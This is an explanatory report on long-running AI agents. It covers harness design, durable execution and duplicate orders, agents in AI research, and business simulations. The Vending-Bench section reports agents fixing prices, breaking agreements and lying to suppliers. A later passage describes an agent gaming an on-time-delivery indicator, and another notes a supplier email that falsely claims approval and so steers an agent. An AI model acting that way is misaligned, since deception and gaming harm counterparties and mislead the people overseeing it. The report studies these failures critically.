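| One feature at a time | Keeps the agent from starting everything at once | Anthropic dropped it with Opus 4.6 for builds of a few hours |
| An evaluator after each stage | Finds faults before the agent builds on them | Anthropic moved it to the end of the build with Opus 4.6 |
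| A judge after each cycle | Decides whether the work is finished | Cursor removed it |
| Elaborate instructions | Tells agents how to organize the work | Asana got better results from a five-sentence prompt |
| Progress files and git | Carry the project's state between sessions | Still in use in the C compiler project with Opus 4.6 |

An Anthropic engineer first made drastic cuts to the company's harness for building applications, could not match the earlier results, and then started removing one part at a time instead. With Opus 4.6, the simplified harness built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator that ran at the end still found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button did not record. Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is at the edge of what the model can do, but not when the task is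 easier.

The evaluator also needed work before it was useful. In early runs it found real faults, rated them unimportant and approved the program. The engineer read its logs and corrected its instructions over several rounds. These conclusions come from one engineer's view of a few builds, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. They also depend on the length of the job, since a model that can work for two hours without separate stages may still need those stages over two weeks.

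### How much the published successes can show

The agents did best when they had an older program to compare their work with. The Bun port went into regular use, and the C compiler and the Next.js replacement reproduced most of what the originals do. The design tool and the browser remained demonstrations. This fits the argument for strong tests, but there are other explanations. Sumner had a newer model than Lin and watched the agents closely, and both Lin and Choi set out to run an experiment rather than make a product.

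Nearly all of these accounts come from companies with something to sell. OpenAI, Cursor and Anthropic sell coding agents, and Cloudflare sells the hosting that vinext was first designed for. The companies also choose which projects to write about. Suppose 50 teams each try a build that has a one in ten chance of working. About five will succeed, and if only those five publish, readers will see the same results as if five teams had tried a build that always works.

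Some of the accounts include failures, which makes them more informative. Lin describes the designs that did not work, and Anthropic reports Krieger's two discarded runs. Carlini had given the same compiler project to earlier models. Most versions of Opus 4 could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Since the task stayed much the same, this history is better evidence of progress than a single success, although Carlini may also have improved the harness.

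The projects' run times show very little, partly because a stuck agent can also run for a week. Carlini's script started a new session whenever one ended and would have continued forever, so its two-week run time partly reflects a decision about when to stop. Cursor's browser and Cloudflare's framework both took about a week, but up to 2,000 agents worked on the browser without guidance, while an engineer chose every task for the framework.

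Companies could make such reports much more convincing by announcing the project, the test and the budget beforehand, and publishing the result whatever it was. They could also name the exact version of the code they tested. In Cursor's case, naming the version would have let an outsider check on the first day whether the browser compiled.

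## Plans with slow results, other people and changing conditions

The agents that wrote a compiler or ported Bun could test a change within minutes. Stock Replenisher, the parts-ordering agent in Prakash's *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, may have to wait a month to find out whether an order was right. It starts work when a manufacturer's supply of a part falls below the safety stock, a reserve against late deliveries and changes in demand, and then has to wait for approval and delivery.

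### How slow plans differ from large ones

The table compares the port of the hotel-booking service with three plans that are slow for other reasons.

| | Port of a web service | Purchase of parts | Research experiment | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until a result | Minutes | Weeks | Days to months | Months |
| Cost of a second try | Some computing | A return or a second order | Another full run | Lost money and customers |
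| What changes meanwhile | Very little | Prices, stock, delivery dates | Other teams' results, available computers | Seasons, competitors, tastes |
| Agreed test | Same responses as before | Right parts, on time, at the approved price | Partly a matter of judgment | Profit, but over what period? |

If each purchase takes three weeks, an agent can complete only 17 in a row in a year. Retries also differ from those in the arithmetic of checked units, where the agent could discard a bad unit and try again with the same chance of success. A company can't discard a truckload of the wrong bearings for free, and the right ones may be sold out by the time it reorders.

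Slow results are often also noisy. Suppose a shop sells 20 drinks a day on average, and an agent makes a change that raises sales by 10%. Even if sales otherwise vary only by chance, the agent needs about 82 days of sales figures before the change and 82 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It could test only two such changes a year. Weather, holidays and a new café next door would make the comparison harder.

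### Durable execution step by step

During a wait of several weeks, the agent's server may crash or restart for an update. In a common setup, a queue then gives the unfinished job to another worker. *Durable Agents* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that this worker starts again from step one, so the same model calls are billed twice.

Durable execution avoids this by saving the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. The software that runs the agent's program, called the runtime, keeps these results in permanent storage. A purchase of bearings could go like this:

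1. The program asks three suppliers for quotes, and the runtime saves their replies.
2. The model chooses supplier B, at €4.10 per bearing, and the runtime saves the choice.
3. The program asks the manager for approval and pauses.
4. The server crashes overnight.
5. The runtime starts the program again from the beginning. When the program reaches the request for quotes, the runtime returns the saved replies without contacting the suppliers. It returns the saved choice without calling the model.
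6. The program reaches the approval and pauses again. When the manager agrees, it places the order, and the runtime saves the supplier's confirmation.

The runtime has to save the model's choice because a model can produce different outputs from the same prompt. Airbyte, a data software company, retells an example from the engineer Jack Vanlightly in which a program charges a customer twice. When the program runs again after a failure, it reads a different value and follows another branch, which makes the second charge. Stock Replenisher could make a similar mistake if it called the model again after the crash. The model might choose supplier C, although the manager was approving a price from supplier B.

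Restate, which sells durable execution software, says that a program must keep track of which approvals and timers it is waiting for, and how much time each timer has left, even if it restarts. Suppose the agent should remind the manager after two days, and the server restarts after a day and a half. The reminder should go out half a day later, but a simple timer would wait another two days. The program should also use no computing resources while it waits, since an approval may take a month.

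### Retries that repeat an action

A crash can also happen after the agent has acted but before the runtime has saved the result. If the server crashes just after the supplier receives an order, the saved record looks the same as if the order had never gone out, so the runtime repeats the step and the supplier receives a second order. Engineers call this "at least once" execution, because every step is sure to run but some may run twice. According to Foojay's *Your Agent's Tool Calls Will Run Twice* (2026), every tool call a language model makes eventually runs twice.

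A lost reply causes the same trouble without a crash. *Idempotency in REST API Design* (Raja, 2026) describes an app that requests two seats at an event and loses its connection before the answer arrives, so it can't tell whether the server booked them. Suppose a purchasing agent sends 1,000 orders, of which 10 never reach the supplier and another 10 arrive but have their replies lost. If the agent resends every order that gets no reply, it places 10 duplicate orders, but if it never resends, the company goes without 10 deliveries.

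The usual remedy is to make the request idempotent, which means that repeating it has the same intended effect as sending it once. The sender attaches a unique key to the order, and if a second request arrives with the same key, the supplier doesn't create another order. Raja recommends creating one key per booking, saving it with the details before the first attempt, and resending the same key and details after a timeout or restart. An agent can easily undo this protection if it rewrites the order after a restart and attaches a new key, because the supplier then can't recognize the duplicate.

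The supplier's system must also support such keys, and many suppliers take orders by email. When a message may have gone out, Bartak (2026), in *“Canceled” Doesn’t Mean It Didn’t Happen*, recommends recording the delivery as uncertain, checking with the sending service, and blocking automatic resending. For a large order, a phone call to the supplier may be the best check.

Replies can also arrive after the agent has stopped waiting for them. Foojay's *When an agent dies after saying yes* (2026) describes a worker program that accepts a job and then crashes. The assignment expires, but a response still arrives late. In purchasing, the agent might give supplier B three days to confirm an order, hear nothing and order from supplier C instead. If B confirms on the fourth day, the company has bought the bearings twice, even though no step ran twice. The agent should have canceled the first order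 and waited for B to confirm the cancellation before placing the second.

### Why surviving a crash is not the same as being correct

Durable execution preserves wrong decisions as well as right ones. Suppose supplier B's price of €4.10 was for a box of ten bearings, but the model read it as the price of one. The company needs 500 bearings, so the agent decides to order 500 boxes. The runtime saves this decision and restores it after every crash. An ordinary program would lose the decision in a crash and call the model again, which might then read the quote correctly.

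An agent may not see the outcome of its actions, which is the first problem Prakash's article lists under "Durable is not the same as correct". For example, a supplier might ship bearings of the wrong size. The carrier reports a successful delivery, the agent closes the task, and only the warehouse worker who opens the box could know about the mistake. The plan should therefore require someone to confirm the part number and quantity, and the agent should keep the task open until they do.

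Facts can also change while the agent waits. A supplier may raise the price after the company has ordered, ask a question or not answer at all. Suppose a price has a 5% chance of changing on any given day. The chance that it has changed at least once is 10% after a two-day wait for approval and 66% after three weeks. A quote saved on Monday may therefore be out of date, so the agent should check the price and stock level again just before ordering. The manager can approve a range, such as "up to €4.30 each, until Friday", so that a small change doesn't start another two-day wait.

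The agent's program may change too. If engineers add a budget check before the approval step while 40 orders are waiting, the program will reach a step for which the runtime has no saved result when it restarts. The article also lists memory and "text that steers the agent" as separate problems. A supplier might claim by email that the manager has already agreed to a higher price, and if the model acts on this claim, durable execution will reliably carry out the order.

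Many of these mistakes are hard to undo. Bartak distinguishes between stopping an agent, preventing its later steps, restoring an earlier state and compensating for what has happened. Stopping Stock Replenisher doesn't recall an order it has already emailed. The company can return the goods, but that only compensates for the mistake, because the company pays for the shipping and still has no bearings.

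Restoring a record can cause new damage. Suppose the agent wrongly changes a stock figure from 900 to 400, and a worker who has just used 50 bearings then changes it to 350. Restoring the 900 would erase the worker's entry. Bartak proposes checking the record's version as part of the write, so that the restoration fails if anyone has changed the record since the agent's change.

### What agents do in AI research

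Research is slow partly because experiments take time to run and people need time to judge the results. In November 2026, OpenAI published new figures on its own researchers' use of agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). The table gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed tasks without human intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

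| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 | August 1 to October 18, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Work that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | | | 79% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | | | 25% |

At a 46% success rate per task, an agent would complete five such tasks in a row without help about 2% of the time, assuming the outcomes are independent. The improvement since March is also hard to interpret because, as OpenAI cautions, researchers may have changed what they give to agents. They may simply have learned which tasks agents do well.

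The estimate in the last row counts only successes without human intervention. Udinmwen (2026), writing for TechRadar, describes the other 75% as the failure rate on complex inference coding, which is writing the code that produces a model's answers for users, but some of those attempts may have worked after a researcher stepped in. The September installment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention.

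The gap between 79% and 25% is more likely to come from the size of each decision than from the speed of testing. An agent that monitors a training run reads some measurements and decides whether anything looks wrong, while an agent that writes inference code has to make many choices that work together. The gap doesn't fit the idea that agents do best wherever testing is quick, because engineers can run inference code and time it within minutes, whereas a training run can last for weeks.

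OpenAI's September analysis also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Research with slow or disputed results is the most likely to be missing from such figures, so they provide little evidence of how well agents do it. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's staff criticized the agents' research judgment, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026).

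Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research and development that AI performs. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that "led" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by how long people would need to do them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

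The 26% is therefore a share of all the work, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on the work that researchers chose to delegate. Neither measures how much research an agent could do unsupervised. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it and ran a quick test of the repair. It then asked an engineer to decide whether to put the repair into use, a step that would affect other people.

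### Running a business for a year

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, runs a simulated vending machine and several real shops. In the simulation, an agent manages the machine for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes this as a test of whether an agent stays coherent over a very long run. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* gives the rules. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and goes bankrupt after missing ten days of payments. It finds suppliers online and negotiates with them by email. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the goods, deliveries can be late, and the agent can't reverse a payment.

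A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, but the model can keep only 69,000 tokens in its context, so it needs notes and reminders. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. During the year, the balance is a poor guide for the agent because even a good purchase of stock lowers it.

In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines on the same simulated San Francisco street, where they could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), it also broke 11 agreements, far more than the others, and lied to suppliers.

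By the benchmark's score, this was the best performance. A real company that fixed prices and lied to its suppliers could face fines and lawsuits, and might have no suppliers the following year. Those consequences mostly come after the twelve months the benchmark measures. Dishonesty didn't guarantee a good score, however. In another Vending-Bench test, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most runs and still underperformed, according to Distill Intelligence, which tracks news about AI companies.

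ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026) reports that the agents in Andon Labs' projects planned poorly for the long term and that people could manipulate them. The projects include a shop in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm, radio stations and physical vending machines.

IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) gives a longer account of a project with Anthropic. In the first phase, an agent researched suppliers, answered customers, set prices and kept stock, but the business wasn't profitable. The agent's mistakes added up, and customers exploited its discounts. The second phase went better, but the companies had introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles all at once, so nobody knows which of these helped. Researchers could test one change at a time by repeating the year in a simulation, but they can't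 repeat a real shop's first year.

A real business can be hard to judge even with its accounts at hand. Distill Intelligence reports that Mona, the agent at the café, had sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor, but we can't tell from that figure whether the café made a profit. Mona also accepted a loss on one event to gain exposure. The event was a good investment if the guests become regular customers and a mistake if they don't, but nobody could have known which on the day.

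### Substitutes for a quick test

A company that can't wait for the final result can track an indicator that changes sooner. For research, the easiest indicators to collect are the amount of code, the number of experiments and the agents' run time. The Rundown AI reports that agents at OpenAI were running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, but notes that this is weak evidence of the quality of the work. OpenAI warned in September that such figures are hard to interpret. For instance, the number of experiments per researcher had reached a record, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a great deal.

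More code can be an especially misleading sign of progress, as the discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR shows. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on other work, and every finished project needs both in the same proportion. If agents made coding instant, the researchers could finish at most twice as many projects. If the amount of code still rose eightfold, at least three quarters of it would go into something other than finished projects of the old kind, perhaps into trying out many more ideas, most of them bad.

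METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks, an indicator closer to the goal. The rate was 1.9 times its historical level, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, a year's worth of improvement would take about six months, with a range of four to eight months across the interval. METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. But this was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Research with less clear goals may not have sped up as much.

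An indicator can also become unreliable once an agent tries to improve it. If a company judges Stock Replenisher by the share of orders that arrive on time, the agent can raise that share by choosing suppliers that promise later dates. The company could check past orders to see whether a higher share coincided with fewer production stops, but that would only show how the indicator worked when nobody was trying to raise it.

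Scheduled human review catches some of these problems, but a reviewer can't read everything. If an agent makes 200 decisions a week, three of them bad, and a manager checks 20 at random every Friday, the manager has only a 27% chance of seeing any of the bad ones. The review may also come too late, for example after the agent has paid for an order. It makes more sense to review large or irreversible decisions before the agent acts, and to use the weekly sample for the rest.

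Later review works best where mistakes are easy to correct. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. Withdrawing a manuscript after a day does little harm. If a purchasing agent had made a similar error in a formula for reorder quantities, the company might not have discovered it until the wrong quantities were delivered.

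A small trial limits the damage in advance. The company could order 50 bearings from a new supplier before ordering 5,000, and learn whether the size is right and the quality acceptable, but not whether the supplier can make 5,000 on time. Small trials also tend to miss rare problems. If a new refund policy causes serious trouble for 3% of customers, a trial with 100 customers has about a 5% chance of showing no trouble. Applied to 10,000 customers, the same policy would affect about 300 people.

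A trial of a slow process is also slow. A trial order of 50 bearings takes the same three weeks to arrive as an order of 5,000, so a factory already below its safety stock may have to place the full order before the trial bearings arrive.
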